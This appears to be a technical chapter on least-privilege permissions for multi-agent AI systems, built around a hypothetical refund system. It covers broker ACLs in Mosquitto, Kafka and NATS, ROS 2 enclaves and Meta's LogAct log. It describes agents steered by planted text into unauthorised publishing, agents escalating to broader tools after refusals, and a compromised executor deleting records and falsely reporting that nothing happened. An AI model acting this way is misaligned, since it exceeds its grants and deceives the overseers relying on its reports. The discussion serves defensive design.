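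Agents make these logs harder to read. After a refusal, an ordinary program usually stops or repeats the request, while an agent may try something else, as Progent's message encourages. Yang and colleagues found that failures make agents more likely to use more powerful tools, so one missing permission could lead to a series of requests for broader ones. The first refusal in the series is probably the one to investigate.

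Before enforcing a policy, an operator can run a trial in which the enforcement point allows every request but records those it would have refused. A trial can reveal all of a process's missing permissions in one run, whereas enforcement may stop the process at the first. A trial tests an existing policy, unlike a tool that generates one from observed behavior.

A trial can still miss rare needs, as a recording can. At 200 tickets a day, a one-week trial has about a 6% chance of missing the one refund in 500 that needs the archive of old orders. A trial also gives no protection while it lasts. Since few processes need `approvals` or the payment service, the company could enforce the rules for those two from the first day and limit the trial to the rest.

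### Why read-only access still allows disclosure

Allowing every read and restricting only writes can expose data, though it may save an operator work. A read doesn't change the resource, but it brings data into the agent's context, and the agent can put that data into anything it is able to send. Zhou and Zhang therefore treat permission to read a document and permission to transmit it as separate. Some reads also transmit data, as when an agent puts a customer's phone number in the address of a web page it requests.

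Scores based on what a tool can change do not measure the risk of exposing confidential data. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and deliberately leaves confidentiality out of them. Reading salaries in a private GitHub repository therefore gets the same weight as reading a public bug report, so the proposal tracks access to sensitive data separately.

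A second restriction can help when a malicious server gets access to a secret. In AgentBound's test with a private key, the container blocked only the network, so the server read the key but couldn't send it anywhere. This protection doesn't work for a process that has to communicate. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports that grants for individual calls can't be used to inspect sensitive content that an agent sends as an ordinary argument to an authorized destination.

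In the refund system, a compromised planner could ask the records researcher for a customer's home address. The researcher is allowed to read the order and publish to `notes.records`, so every check would pass and the planner would receive the address. The order database could prevent this by returning only the price and delivery status, if the refund decision requires nothing else.

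## How a message broker controls publishing and subscribing

In the refund system, the broker enforces all 14 topic permissions. How well it does this depends on the product, because each broker has its own rule syntax and defaults. A rule that looks narrow in one broker can allow unrestricted access in another.

### One message from sender to receiver

Suppose the web researcher learns from a courier's page that the parcel for order 1182 arrived on Monday, and publishes this to `notes.web`. Mosquitto's *Dynamic Security* describes the checks that Mosquitto, an open-source broker, can apply. Mosquitto uses MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol common in networks of sensors and other devices. With these checks, the message goes through six steps:

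1. The planner and the web researcher each connect to the broker and authenticate, for example with a password or a certificate.
2. The planner asks to subscribe to `notes.web`. The broker checks that it may, and records the subscription.
3. The web researcher sends its message. The broker checks that it may publish to `notes.web`, and the message goes no further if it may not.
4. The broker looks for subscriptions that match the topic and finds the planner's.
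5. The broker checks whether the planner may receive a message on this topic.
6. The broker delivers the message.

The checks in steps 2 and 5 overlap, and the one in step 2 is usually enough. The one in step 5 is useful for broad subscriptions. For example, an administrator could let an auditing program subscribe to every topic under `notes` and still block delivery of anything from `notes.records`.

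Apache Kafka, a broker that companies often use for large streams of data, stores messages and lets receivers fetch them. A receiver needs read permission for every fetch, so Kafka doesn't need a separate check at delivery.

### Why publishing to an agent means instructing it

The broker can only control who publishes to a topic and who subscribes to it. It can't apply a rule such as "the web researcher may write to the planner", because neither the web researcher's message nor the planner's subscription names the other process. The broker needs both controls. If it checked only publishers, any process could read the order details in `notes.records`. If it checked only subscribers, any process could publish an approval, and the payer would receive it through its authorized subscription.

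An unwanted subscriber can mainly read messages it shouldn't, but an unwanted publisher can do more when the subscriber is an agent. A program that receives temperature readings treats them as numbers, whereas an agent's model may follow instructions in a message. Permission to publish to `tasks.records` is therefore in practice permission to direct a process that can read customers' orders. Administrators reviewing a publish permission should check what the topic's subscribers can do.

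*MIVAIS* (Stähle, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform on which people and software agents analyze data together. Each agent or role can have four lists: the parts of a shared state it can read, the parts it can change, the channels it can publish to and the channels it can subscribe to. A component called the Permission Guard checks every request against these lists. In one demonstration, an insight agent looks for patterns in the data and a recommendation agent suggests charts. When the user picks one of the suggested actions, the insight agent instructs the recommendation agent to apply it to later charts. The insight agent can thus influence recommendations it does not write. The designers intended this, but someone who checked only which agents can change the recommendations would miss this influence.

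Some systems check policy before a message reaches the broker. *Federation of Agents* (Giusti, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from CERN in which a coordinating agent divides a task and assigns the parts over MQTT. To choose an agent, the coordinator multiplies several scores, one of which is 0 if the agent lacks a permission the work requires and 1 otherwise, so an agent without the permission can't be chosen. The chosen agents form a group and exchange drafts and criticism on a channel named `foa/clusters/{cluster_id}/channel`. The score can't stop another client from publishing to that channel. Only the broker can do that, and it needs a new rule for each new group. A single permanent rule for `foa/clusters/+/channel`, where `+` matches any group, would be easier to maintain but would let every agent write to every group.

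### How Mosquitto, Kafka and NATS differ

NATS, a third broker, is popular for its speed and simple deployment. It calls topics "subjects". According to NATS's *Authorization*, subjects are the only kind of resource, and each permission covers publishing or subscribing to a set of them. Apache Kafka's *Authorization and ACLs* describes rules that also specify the operation and the network address a request comes from. Checking the address helps if an attacker steals the web researcher's credential and uses it from another machine, but not if planted text steers the web researcher itself.

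| | Mosquitto | Apache Kafka | NATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule combines | User or role, topic, and type of access | Principal, operation, resource and address | User, subject, and publish or subscribe |
| Wildcards | `+` for one level, `#` for all remaining levels | `*` alone for every name, or a prefix such as `notes.` | `*` for one level, `>` for one or more remaining levels |
| An allow rule and a deny rule both match | Deny wins in an access file; the first match wins in the plugin | Deny wins, judging by an example in the documentation | Deny wins |
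| No authorization set up | Any client that can connect may use any ordinary topic | Sources disagree | The user may do anything |
| Rules exist but none matches | Refuses to publish or subscribe | Refuses, except for designated super users | Refuses if there is an allow list; allows if there is only a deny list |

Mosquitto offers two ways to write access rules. The simpler is a file that lists each user's topics. The broker then refuses access to any topic the file doesn't list, according to Mosquitto's *ACL file*. The other is the Dynamic Security plugin, which has roles and groups that an administrator can change while the broker is running.

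The plugin uses the first rule that matches. It checks a process's own roles before those of its groups, and it checks each set from highest to lowest priority. If an administrator puts all six refund processes into one group and forbids that group to publish to `approvals`, the rule has no effect on a process whose own role allows it to publish there. If two roles have the same priority, the plugin checks them in alphabetical order, so renaming a role can change who has access.

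Mosquitto's defaults can also allow too much access. If the configuration file defines no network connections, Mosquitto accepts clients without a username, though only from the same machine. A developer who runs all six refund processes on one laptop with these settings has no authentication and no topic permissions. Since version 2.1, the plugin can create its own starting configuration, which includes a role called "client" that can read and write every application topic. An administrator who assigns this role to all six processes grants every permission in the 84-cell access matrix.

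It isn't clear what Kafka does if nobody chooses an authorizer, the component that applies its access rules. Conduktor's *Kafka ACLs* warns that these rules are off by default, which lets any authenticated principal do anything. AxonOps' *ACL Configuration* likewise lists no default authorizer. But Apache Kafka's *KIP-801*, the design document for the current authorizer, describes it as the default in clusters that use Kafka's newer way of storing metadata. An operator can avoid relying on the default by naming the authorizer explicitly, and can then test it with a request that should be denied.

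With an authorizer in place, Kafka refuses requests that no rule allows. A setting called `allow.everyone.if.no.acl.found` makes it accept requests to any resource that has no rules. If the company turned it on and then added the `limits` topic, every process could publish a new refund limit until someone wrote the topic's first rule, which would block everyone it didn't cover.

### Writing the web researcher's rules

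NATS separates the parts of a name with dots, so the refund system's topics need no changes. These are the web researcher's two permissions:

```
authorization {
  users: [
    {
      user: web-researcher
      password: $WEB_RESEARCHER_PASSWORD
      permissions: {
        publish:   { allow: ["notes.web"] }
        subscribe: { allow: ["tasks.web"] }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

Each allow list also denies every subject it omits. If planted text leads the web researcher to publish to `approvals`, the server drops the message, returns an error and logs the user and the subject. The connection stays open, so the web researcher can keep working.

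The payer's rules are easier to get wrong because the payer subscribes to `approvals` and publishes nothing. An administrator, or a program that generates grants, might write this as `publish: []`. NATS treats an empty list as no restriction, so the payer could publish to every topic in the system and approve its own payments. Leaving out the `publish` line has the same effect. The correct rule is `publish: { deny: [">"] }`. Intake publishes and never subscribes, so an empty subscribe list would let it read every topic.

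A default policy doesn't fix this, because NATS applies default permissions only to users who have none of their own. Once the payer has its own entry for subscribing, NATS ignores the defaults for publishing as well.

### What one wildcard gives back

Suppose the administrator expects the web researcher to need more topics for its notes and changes its publish list from `notes.web` to `notes.*`. The list still has one entry, but that entry also covers `notes.records`. The web researcher can again publish false order details to a topic the planner trusts, which is what made the shared researcher role dangerous. If both researchers can publish to `notes.*` and subscribe to `tasks.*`, each has all four permissions it had under the shared role, even though each still has its own credential and policy entry.

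The wildcard is worse than the role in one respect, because it also covers topics that don't exist yet. If the company later adds `notes.fraud`, the web researcher can publish there as soon as the topic exists, whereas the role's four permissions would stay the same until somebody changed them.

NATS recommends granting permissions with a wildcard rather than a list of subjects. In its example, an order service publishes events such as `orders.created` and `orders.shipped`, and the wildcard `orders.>` saves the administrator from adding `orders.refunded` later. This is good advice when one service owns everything under the prefix. In the refund system, two processes share the prefix `notes`, so `notes.>` would cover both processes' topics. Naming topics after their owners, as in `web.notes` and `records.notes`, would make a wildcard safe, because `web.>` would cover only the web researcher's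 topics. A bare `>` is never safe for an ordinary process because it covers every subject, including those that control NATS's storage system when it is running.

Wildcard syntax differs between brokers. Kafka treats `*` as a wildcard only when it stands alone, so a rule for `notes.*` would match neither topic. The equivalent in Kafka is a rule for the prefix `notes.`, with the final dot, because the prefix `notes` would also match a topic called `notes-private`. Prefix rules are easy to overlook in a review. When an administrator looks up the rules for `notes.records`, Kafka by default lists only those written for that exact name. The administrator needs an extra option to see the prefix rule that gives the web researcher access.

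Mosquitto has a feature that gives some of the convenience of a wildcard without the shared authority. In its access file, `%u` stands for the username of whichever client is asking. MQTT separates levels with slashes, so the rule would be:

```
pattern write notes/%u
```

A process with the username `web` can then publish to `notes/web` but not to `notes/records`. If the company runs 50 copies of the records researcher, each with its own username, this one line gives each copy a different topic, and the planner can read them all by subscribing to `notes/+`. The administrator maintains one rule, as with a role, but each process gets its own grant. The method is safe only if no username is a wildcard. Mosquitto once had a vulnerability that let a client bypass the rules by using `+` or `#` as its name. By default, it now refuses such names before passing a check to a plugin.

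### What topic permissions leave unchecked

A topic permission covers every message on the topic, regardless of the message's contents. Wolf, Pallas and Tai (2021), in *Messaging with Purpose Limitation*, note that researchers have built brokers that let subscribers filter messages by content, for example to receive only temperatures above a certain value, but that these have remained mostly academic. Even such a broker could test only the fields it could parse, so it could reject a proposal for more than $500 but couldn't check whether the parcel had really gone missing.

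The broker also doesn't check a name that the sender writes inside a message. It authenticates the connection, but brokers generally don't attach the sender's authenticated identity to the messages they deliver, unlike Lampson's system, which put the sender's number at the front of every message. If the payer's code looks for the line `approved_by: approver`, any process that can publish to `approvals` can write that line. The topic is better evidence, because as long as only the approver can publish to `approvals`, a message there must have come from the approver or from someone using its credential. Once a second process has the permission, the topic shows only that one of the two sent the message. *Secure and Dynamic Publish/Subscribe* (Jasper and Köpsell, 2023) presents LCMsec, a system without a broker that has the same limitation, because its shared key proves only that some member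 of a group sent a message. A digital signature from each sender would show which one sent it.

Reply channels need their own rules. In NATS, a process can send a request and wait for the answer on a temporary subject that begins with `_INBOX.`. If the planner asked the records researcher about an order this way, it would need permission to subscribe to its own inbox. The usual rule, also used in the current NATS tutorial, allows `_INBOX.>`. According to an older NATS page, any client with this permission can receive everyone's replies. If the web researcher had it too, it could read the order details sent to the planner, even without permission on `notes.records`. The page recommends a narrower prefix for each client, or separate accounts that share no subjects. A service can also be given permission to answer only the requests it receives. By default, according to NATS, this allows one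 reply per request, with no time limit.

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends users' session tokens over reply channels. Lightfall controls experiments at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays, and is being tested at the Advanced Light Source in California. Its instruments, control panels and scanning procedures are available on a NATS bus, where any authenticated participant can subscribe or send to them. Before an outside program can act, it must give its name and version, and the scientist at the controls must approve it. Lightfall then sends the scientist's session tokens to the program's reply inbox, and the program can use them until the session ends.

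Sending the tokens to an inbox is safer than publishing them on an open subject, but other participants can still receive them if they can subscribe to `_INBOX.>`. Encrypting the connections won't prevent this, because those participants have legitimate connections. Keeping the tokens private would require a separate inbox permission for each participant. The approval step also relies on the name a program gives for itself, so a hostile program could use the name of one the scientist trusts.

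In Lightfall, a participant can also learn a lot before it has permission to do anything. Every running copy answers a broadcast on `_lightfall.discover` with its identity and topic prefix, and another subject lists the actions it can perform. This lets a new analysis program start work without manual setup, but it would also give a compromised process a list of targets. Kafka can limit such discovery by requiring a permission called Describe to get information about a topic. Kafka's shortcut for setting up a publisher grants Describe along with permission to write to the topic and to create it, but the web researcher doesn't need permission to create its topic if the topic already exists.

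Refusals don't always appear in the log, either. If a NATS user subscribes to `notes.*` but has a deny rule for `notes.records`, the server accepts the subscription and leaves out the forbidden messages without logging a denial. An administrator who relies on the denial log to find mistakes won't see why the subscriber seems to be missing messages.

### Adding a purpose to the rule

Topic permissions don't depend on why a process wants the data, but European privacy law requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Wolf and colleagues built HivePBAC, an extension that adds purpose to the permission checks in HiveMQ, another MQTT broker.

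Each topic has a set A of allowed purposes and a set P of prohibited ones. Purposes form a tree, so `service` might include `service/refunds` and `service/training`. A subscriber declares one purpose, a. Let T(a) contain a and every purpose above it in the tree. The broker delivers messages only if

T(a) ∩ A ≠ ∅ and T(a) ∩ P = ∅.

Suppose the company allows `service` on `notes.records` but prohibits `service/training`. The planner subscribes for `service/refunds` and receives the messages, because `service` includes that purpose and no prohibition applies to it. A program that subscribes for `service/training` to collect examples for staff training doesn't receive them, because that purpose is prohibited.

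The broker can apply this test when a process subscribes or each time it delivers a message. Testing at subscription leaves less work for delivery, but MQTT can only accept or reject a subscription as a whole, so one prohibited topic under `notes` blocks a subscription to all topics under `notes`. Testing at delivery lets the permitted messages through but repeats the check for every message. HivePBAC offers both, and a mixed mode that rejects a subscription immediately if none of its messages could be permitted and otherwise filters messages at delivery.

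This helps a company keep its own software within the purposes it has declared, but it offers little protection against an attacker. The subscriber states its own purpose, so a compromised process can falsely claim to be working on refunds. By default, HivePBAC also applies no purpose checks to topics that have no purposes set. A company would therefore still need ordinary topic permissions, with the purpose as an additional condition for processes already allowed to subscribe.

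## Where two systems draw the boundary: ROS 2 enclaves and AgentBus entry types

A broker gives an administrator one place to enforce topic permissions. ROS 2 normally has no broker, and its programs send messages directly to one another over DDS (Data Distribution Service), so each program must check the others' permissions. AgentBus, a log that Meta designed for AI agents, has a central check but applies it to the parts of a single agent. In both designs, someone has to decide which software components will share permissions.

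### How DDS checks permissions without a broker

In DDS, a participant is a program on the network. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) describes the files each participant needs and the two authorities that sign them. The identity authority signs a certificate that ties the participant's public key to a name, such as `/web_researcher`. The permissions authority signs a governance file, which contains settings for the whole network, and a permissions file, which lists what one named participant may do.

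The governance file determines whether the permissions have any effect. SROS2, the set of security tools for ROS 2, creates this file automatically. The example file in *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) rejects unauthenticated participants, encrypts messages, and turns on access control for reading and writing every topic.

When two participants first connect, each sends the other its certificate and permissions file, and each checks the other's signatures. If the web researcher tries to publish to `approvals`, the payer's DDS software finds no such permission in the web researcher's file and refuses the connection. The web researcher can't give itself a file with more permissions because it doesn't have the authority's private key to sign one. But an attacker who controls both ends of a connection can skip these checks, whereas with a broker, controlling both ends wouldn't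 be enough.

With two authorities, a company can have one administrator register new participants and another decide what they may do. SROS2 separated the two authorities in December 2018, according to ROS 2's change log, but by default both still use the same certificate (White and Arguedas, 2020, *ROS 2 Security Enclaves*). Anyone with the matching private key can create a participant and give it every permission, so the operator should remove that key before copying the files to a robot.

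ROS 2 leaves all of this off by default. Even after an operator turns it on, the default "permissive" mode lets a program start without security if its security files can't be found. Suppose a spelling mistake in the settings keeps the payer from finding its files. The payer will start, but it won't receive approvals, because participants with security don't communicate with those without it. If the approver has the same problem, the two will communicate with no permission checks at all. Strict mode prevents this because a program can't start if its security files are missing.

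### The order in which DDS reads its rules

The main part of the web researcher's permissions file might look like this:

```
<grant name="/web_researcher">
  <subject_name>CN=/web_researcher</subject_name>
  <validity>
    <not_before>2026-10-01T00:00:00</not_before>
    <not_after>2027-10-01T00:00:00</not_after>
  </validity>
  <allow_rule>
    <domains><id>0</id></domains>
    <publish><topics><topic>rt/notes/web</topic></topics></publish>
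    <subscribe><topics><topic>rt/tasks/web</topic></topics></subscribe>
  </allow_rule>
  <default>DENY</default>
</grant>
```

ROS 2 separates the parts of a name with slashes and adds `rt/` when it passes a topic name to DDS. White, Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *Procedurally Provisioned Access Control for Robotic Systems*, set out the evaluation order. If the web researcher asks to publish to `approvals`, DDS does the following:

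1. It looks for the first grant whose subject name matches the requester's name and whose validity period includes the current date. If there is none, it returns an error.
2. It reads the rules in that grant from top to bottom. A rule matches if it covers the operation, the topic and the domain, which is a numbered group of participants that can communicate.
3. It applies the first matching rule, whether that rule allows or denies the request.
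4. If no rule matches, it applies the grant's default.

Here the request reaches step 4, and the default refuses it. Each grant sets its own default, so one carelessly written file can give a participant default-allow on a network where every other participant has default-deny. The standard was also unclear about defaults. The issue *check_remote_participant when default is ALLOW*, filed with OMG, the standards body responsible for DDS, pointed out that one check looked for an allow rule but ignored a default of ALLOW. OMG has since closed the issue.

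Omitting permissions is safer in DDS than in NATS. OMG's *Permissions grant rule with no specified topic* (2017) settled that a rule without a publish section matches no topics for publishing. The payer publishes nothing, so its administrator can leave that section out.

DDS applies the first rule that matches, so a denial has no effect if it comes after a broader allow rule. *ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (White and Fazzari, 2019) describes the policy format that SROS2 uses to avoid this problem. In this format, deny rules override allow rules, and SROS2 puts the deny rules first when it converts the policy for DDS. The idea came from ComArmor, a policy language that White and colleagues introduced in 2018 and modeled on AppArmor, which restricts programs on Linux. ComArmor also let one profile contain others, but SROS2 dropped this feature to keep the conversion simple.

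An administrator gets this protection only by using the tool. ROS 2's *Setting access controls* also explains how to edit the DDS file by hand and re-sign it, but the order of the rules matters when editing this way.

The example program in that tutorial, the talker, publishes greetings to a topic named `chatter`, but only one of the eight topic entries in its permissions file is for `chatter`. The other seven cover logging, settings and discovery of other programs. Two of those use the pattern `*/talker/*`, which matches any topic with `/talker/` in its name, even one that belongs to another program. On ROS 2, each refund process would also need several permissions beyond the 14 in the table.

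### What the members of an enclave share

A ROS 2 program consists of nodes, each of which does one job, such as reading a camera. An enclave is a group of nodes that share the same credentials and permissions. Several nodes can run in one process, and each node used to have its own DDS participant. White and Arguedas explain that this added too much overhead, so ROS 2 now gives each process one participant that all its nodes share. A participant can have only one identity, so all the nodes in a process must share an enclave.

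Separate credentials for those nodes had offered little protection because nodes in the same process share memory, so code in one node could use another's credentials. A process is therefore the smallest unit that ROS 2 can usefully restrict. An operator can create an enclave for each process, or a larger one for each user account, robot or group of robots.

If the six refund processes ran on one robot, the narrowest choice and the one-robot choice would compare as follows. The permission counts cover only the seven refund topics.

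| | One enclave per process | One enclave per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Security files | 36 | 6 |
| Topic permissions held | 14 | 84 |
| What another participant can verify | Which process it is communicating with | Only that the process belongs to the robot |
| What a stolen key allows | That process's permissions | Every process's permissions |

The single enclave acts as a shared role whose members also share a credential. On a real robot, it could let a compromised camera program publish to `/cmd_vel`, the topic that usually carries speed commands to the wheels. But it makes changes easier, because a new process that uses only existing topics needs no new files.

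There are also choices in between. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues studied a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, running a popular navigation package called Navigation2. Because the package's nodes depend heavily on one another, the researchers suggest giving the planning software one enclave, separate from any enclaves for perception and control. They acknowledge that users have little guidance on where to set these boundaries. Their suggestion seems sensible for code from a single source with similar exposure to attack, although nodes that share an enclave still get each other's permissions.

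Combining processes can also remove permissions. SROS2 writes a profile for each node and merges the profiles within an enclave. If two nodes have allow sets A₁ and A₂ and deny sets D₁ and D₂, then both have

E = (A₁ ∪ A₂) \ (D₁ ∪ D₂).

Suppose the web researcher's profile explicitly denies publishing to `notes/records`, as an extra precaution. If an administrator puts both researchers in one enclave, the records researcher can no longer publish its findings. If the profile relies on default-deny instead, sharing an enclave gives the web researcher permission to publish to `notes/records`.

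ROS 2's *Setting up security* creates separate enclaves for its two example programs, while *Understanding the security keystore* describes a single enclave for all processes as the simplest case. An operator may also have programs share one enclave by accident, because in the 2020 design every program that starts without a named enclave uses the one at the top of the folder.

The operator chooses a process's enclave when starting it, through a command-line option or an environment variable. If a compromised web researcher can read the payer's private key on disk and start new programs, it can start one in the payer's enclave. Separate enclaves therefore also need separate operating-system file permissions.

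### Generating a policy from a running robot

SROS2 can draft a policy by inspecting a robot's software while it runs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe a process with four main steps:

1. The operator starts the software on a controlled network with security off. On an untrusted network, the operator can keep authentication and encryption on and turn off only access control.
2. The command `ros2 security generate_policy` lists the active nodes and the topics each one publishes or subscribes to, and writes these into a policy.
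3. A second command, `generate_artifacts`, turns the policy into keys, certificates and signed permissions files.
4. The operator restarts the software with access control on, looks for denied requests, adds any permissions that are missing and repeats the test until everything works.

The command in step 2 takes a snapshot instead of recording activity over time. ROS 2 programs normally register their publishers and subscribers when they start, so a snapshot of the refund system could find all 14 permissions before the first ticket arrived. But it can easily miss brief events, such as one node's request to another node's service. Like a recording, it also picks up connections the system doesn't need, such as a subscription a developer opened for debugging.

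ROS Index's *nodl to policy* describes a tool that generates a policy from a written description of each node's interface, without running the system. The policy can include rare requests if the developer described them.

The sources disagree somewhat about wildcards. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept them as a compromise when names change, for example when robots join or leave a group. White and Fazzari suggest discouraging them for general use, because a pattern meant for topics and services might also match actions, which are longer tasks that one node asks another to perform.

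### How one rule allowed extra combinations

In 2018, White and colleagues tested whether DDS enforced a generated policy correctly. They recorded the connections used by a ROS 2 demonstration with two nodes, a talker and a listener, and wrote a policy that allowed only those connections. They had each node attempt every operation on every topic and service and compared the results with the policy. DDS allowed some connections that the policy prohibited and blocked others that it permitted.

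The problem came from how ROS 2 Ardent, the release tested, translated names. It put the first part of a name into a DDS partition, a label that groups topics, and the rest into the DDS topic name. A DDS rule lists partitions and topics separately and allows any combination of the two. A rule meant to allow `/foo/bar` and `/baz/spam` would therefore also allow `/baz/bar` and `/foo/spam`. With *k* names that have no parts in common, a single rule allows *k*² combinations, or 25 for five names. Writing a separate rule for each name avoided this but made the files longer.

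Separate rules didn't fix the fault in the test. When a node started, Ardent placed some of its basic services in a partition with no name. A strict policy stopped the talker from reaching its own services, but allowing the unnamed partition also let the talker reach services meant only for the listener. The comparison also revealed unnecessary permissions in SROS2's standard template, left over from a workaround for an older version of DDS.

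ROS 2 has since removed the cause of the mixed-up names. Its change log shows that SROS2 stopped using partitions in June 2018, for the next release, Bouncy. Permissions files now contain the full topic name, as in `rt/notes/web`, so DDS can't recombine the parts. Other DDS software can still use partitions, and OMG (2017) clarified how rules treat them. An allow rule matches only if it lists every partition a publisher or subscriber uses, but a deny rule matches if it lists any one of them.

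### What observers can learn from signed permissions

DDS participants originally exchanged their permissions files before setting up encryption. Each file was signed, which prevented others from changing it but not from reading it. *Network Reconnaissance and Vulnerability Excavation of Secure DDS Systems* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) shows what an observer could learn from these files, even on a network whose governance file required encryption for all messages.

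They simulated a network of 36 participants and recorded its first few seconds of traffic. They used the permissions files to work out which participants could send data to which others. Checking every pair exactly would have taken 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 comparisons, so they first drew a rough map, then used a solver to check only the connections relevant to a given question. They could trace a path from one participant to another, or find the smallest set of participants an attacker would have to disable to cut off a chosen target.

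In the refund system, an observer could see that only one participant publishes to `approvals` and only one subscribes to it. An attacker who wanted to stop refunds would then know which connection to block. Narrower permissions show more accurately which processes communicate with each other. If all six processes shared an enclave, the files would show only that any of them could use any topic, but that is not a good reason to share one.

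The researchers also found two faults in Fast-RTPS, a widely used implementation of DDS. It did not check partition permissions for remote participants, and it swapped the pattern and the name when checking topics. A participant could therefore request a topic whose name was a pattern, such as `notes/*`, and gain access because the pattern matched `notes/web` in its permissions.

Their simplest remedy for the disclosure is to send the permissions only after encryption begins. This might add another exchange of messages, and a single compromised participant could still collect everyone's files. Replacing topic names with keyed codes would hide them from casual observers, but an attacker could often guess ROS 2 names, and wildcards would no longer work. A participant could also carry a separate signed token for each permission and show only the ones it needs, but this would mean managing many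 more tokens.

The study examined version 1.1 of the standard, from July 2018. OMG's *DDS Security* (2026) lists version 1.2, adopted in February 2026, but a new standard doesn't change the software already running on robots. An operator can check a particular system by recording a connection as it starts and looking for readable topic names.

SROS2 policies also no longer depend on DDS. ROS Index lists a tool that converts them for Zenoh, another messaging system ROS 2 can use. The policy stays the same, but DDS's evaluation order and handshake don't necessarily apply under Zenoh.

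### AgentBus: permissions for the parts of one agent

ROS 2 can't protect the parts of one process from each other. In *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a design from Meta, an agent's parts can run as separate processes with different permissions. Each agent has a log called an AgentBus, and its parts can add entries to the log but can't remove any.

The Driver sends the conversation to a language model and records the action the model proposes, which the paper calls an intention. Voters, which can be fixed rules or language models, judge the intention. The Decider records a commit if the votes meet its requirements and an abort if they don't. The Executor carries out committed actions and records the results.

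Each entry has one of nine types, and a component may append or read only the types it has permission for. In this table, A means append, R means read and (R) means optional reading:

| Entry type | Driver | Voters | Decider | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference input | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Inference output | A, R | (R) | – | – |
| Intention | A | R | – | – |
| Vote | – | A, (R) | R | – |
| Commit | – | – | A | R |
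| Abort | R | – | A | – |
| Result | R | – | – | A |
| Mail | R | – | – | – |
| Policy | R | R | R | R |

Inference input is the text sent to the model. The paper includes it among the nine entry types but doesn't specify who may append or read it. In a sample log it appears just before each model output, so presumably the Driver writes it. Outside parties write mail, which carries messages including the user's request, and policy entries, which change the rules that components follow.

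Excluding inference input and the optional reading, the four components have 17 of 64 possible permissions. The Executor has three, which let it read commits, read policy and append results. The entry types resemble topics in the refund system, where a proposal corresponds to an intention and an approval to a commit.

Permissions by type can still be too broad. Balakrishnan and colleagues reserve policy entries for privileged administrators, but a new Driver also appends one to announce that it is replacing the old Driver. If the log checks only the type, a Driver with that permission could also change what the Decider requires for a commit. A separate type for replacing the Driver would avoid this.

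### What a compromised Executor can still do

The Executor is especially exposed because it runs code written by a language model. Suppose planted text leads the model to write code that takes over the Executor, and the Voters fail to notice. The compromised Executor still can't append a commit for its next action, because the log doesn't accept commits from it. It also can't append a vote, an intention or a new policy. This protection requires the Voters and the Decider to run on separate infrastructure from the Executor, under different identities. Otherwise, the Executor could rewrite their code or use their credentials.

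The Executor can still use its access to the environment (the files, databases and services it works on). The log controls what the Executor writes to it, but can't make the Executor wait for a commit before changing a database. A compromised Executor could delete records without permission and then report that nothing had happened. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest comparing the log with the environment to catch such false reports, which might reveal the damage but wouldn't prevent it. A tighter sandbox would limit the damage, but they object that it would make the agent less useful in production systems.

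The payer in the refund system is in the same position, since it can use the payment service without an approval. The service could prevent this by requiring the approver's digital signature on each payment.

The Executor can also influence the model through its results. The Driver passes these results to the model, so a false one can lead to a harmful intention, although the Voters still have to judge that intention. An Executor may also send mail to other agents' logs as part of its work, and those agents' Drivers will pass the text to their models.

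The protection is weaker if the components aren't fully separate. Of the three versions Meta built, only LogClaw can separate the Driver from the Executor. In the paper's experiments, the Voters and the Decider ran in separate processes from the Executor, but the Driver ran alongside it. If the Driver and Executor share a process, an attacker who takes over the Executor gets the permissions of both, nine in total, and can append intentions. ROS 2 nodes that share a process have the same problem. The attacker still couldn't append votes or commits, but none of the experiments tested this with a compromised Executor.

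Some of LogAct's other features need broader permissions. After a crash, the model may instruct the Executor to read the log to find unfinished work, but the table doesn't let the Executor read intentions. In the paper's recovery experiment, another agent mailed the old intentions to the replacement agent, so the replacement's Executor didn't need permission to read the old log.

In another experiment, a supervisor agent read the logs of six agents that were adding type annotations to a large codebase, and sent them advice by mail. The group did 17% more work and used 41% fewer tokens than without a supervisor. But the supervisor needed to read all six logs and send mail to all six Drivers, so an attacker who took it over could see everything those agents recorded and send text to each of their models.

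## Temporary grants, revocation and messages already sent

Once the records researcher has finished with order 1182, its permission to read that order is excess authority. The company can avoid this with leases, which are grants that expire at a set time unless someone renews them. Just-in-time elevation is the practice of granting extra permissions only when a task needs them.

### The life of a temporary grant

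For the records researcher, a lease could work like this:

1. The researcher starts with a small baseline, its two topic permissions, and can't read any order.
2. When a ticket about order 1182 arrives, it requests permission to read that order.
3. The issuer, the component that gives out credentials, compares the request with an upper limit. The researcher's role allows reading orders, so the request passes. A request to edit the order would fail.
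4. The issuer creates a credential that works for order 1182 and expires in ten minutes.
5. The permission ends when the time runs out, or earlier if the researcher releases it or an operator revokes it.

With 200 tickets a day and a 10-minute grant for each, the researcher could read an average of 200 × 10 / 1,440 ≈ 1.4 orders at any moment, instead of all 20,000. An attacker who controlled the researcher all day would still see 200 orders, and could request others unless the issuer checked each request against an open ticket.

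A lease's main advantage is that it ends even if everyone forgets about it. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) proposes that agents without a task hold almost no permissions. A lease would end when the task finishes, the time or budget runs out, an operator orders a stop, or the process misses a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still running. A rule set in advance would determine whether a tool call already under way finishes or stops. So far, this design has had only small tests on a prototype.

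### Approval requests and the 93% figure

If a person decides each request, a smaller baseline means more interruptions, and people who see many prompts may stop reading them. The best-known figure, that users approve 93% of permission prompts, comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which gives no sample size, period or method. The figure also doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes, because a careful user would approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

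Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports a 97% approval rate, although users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

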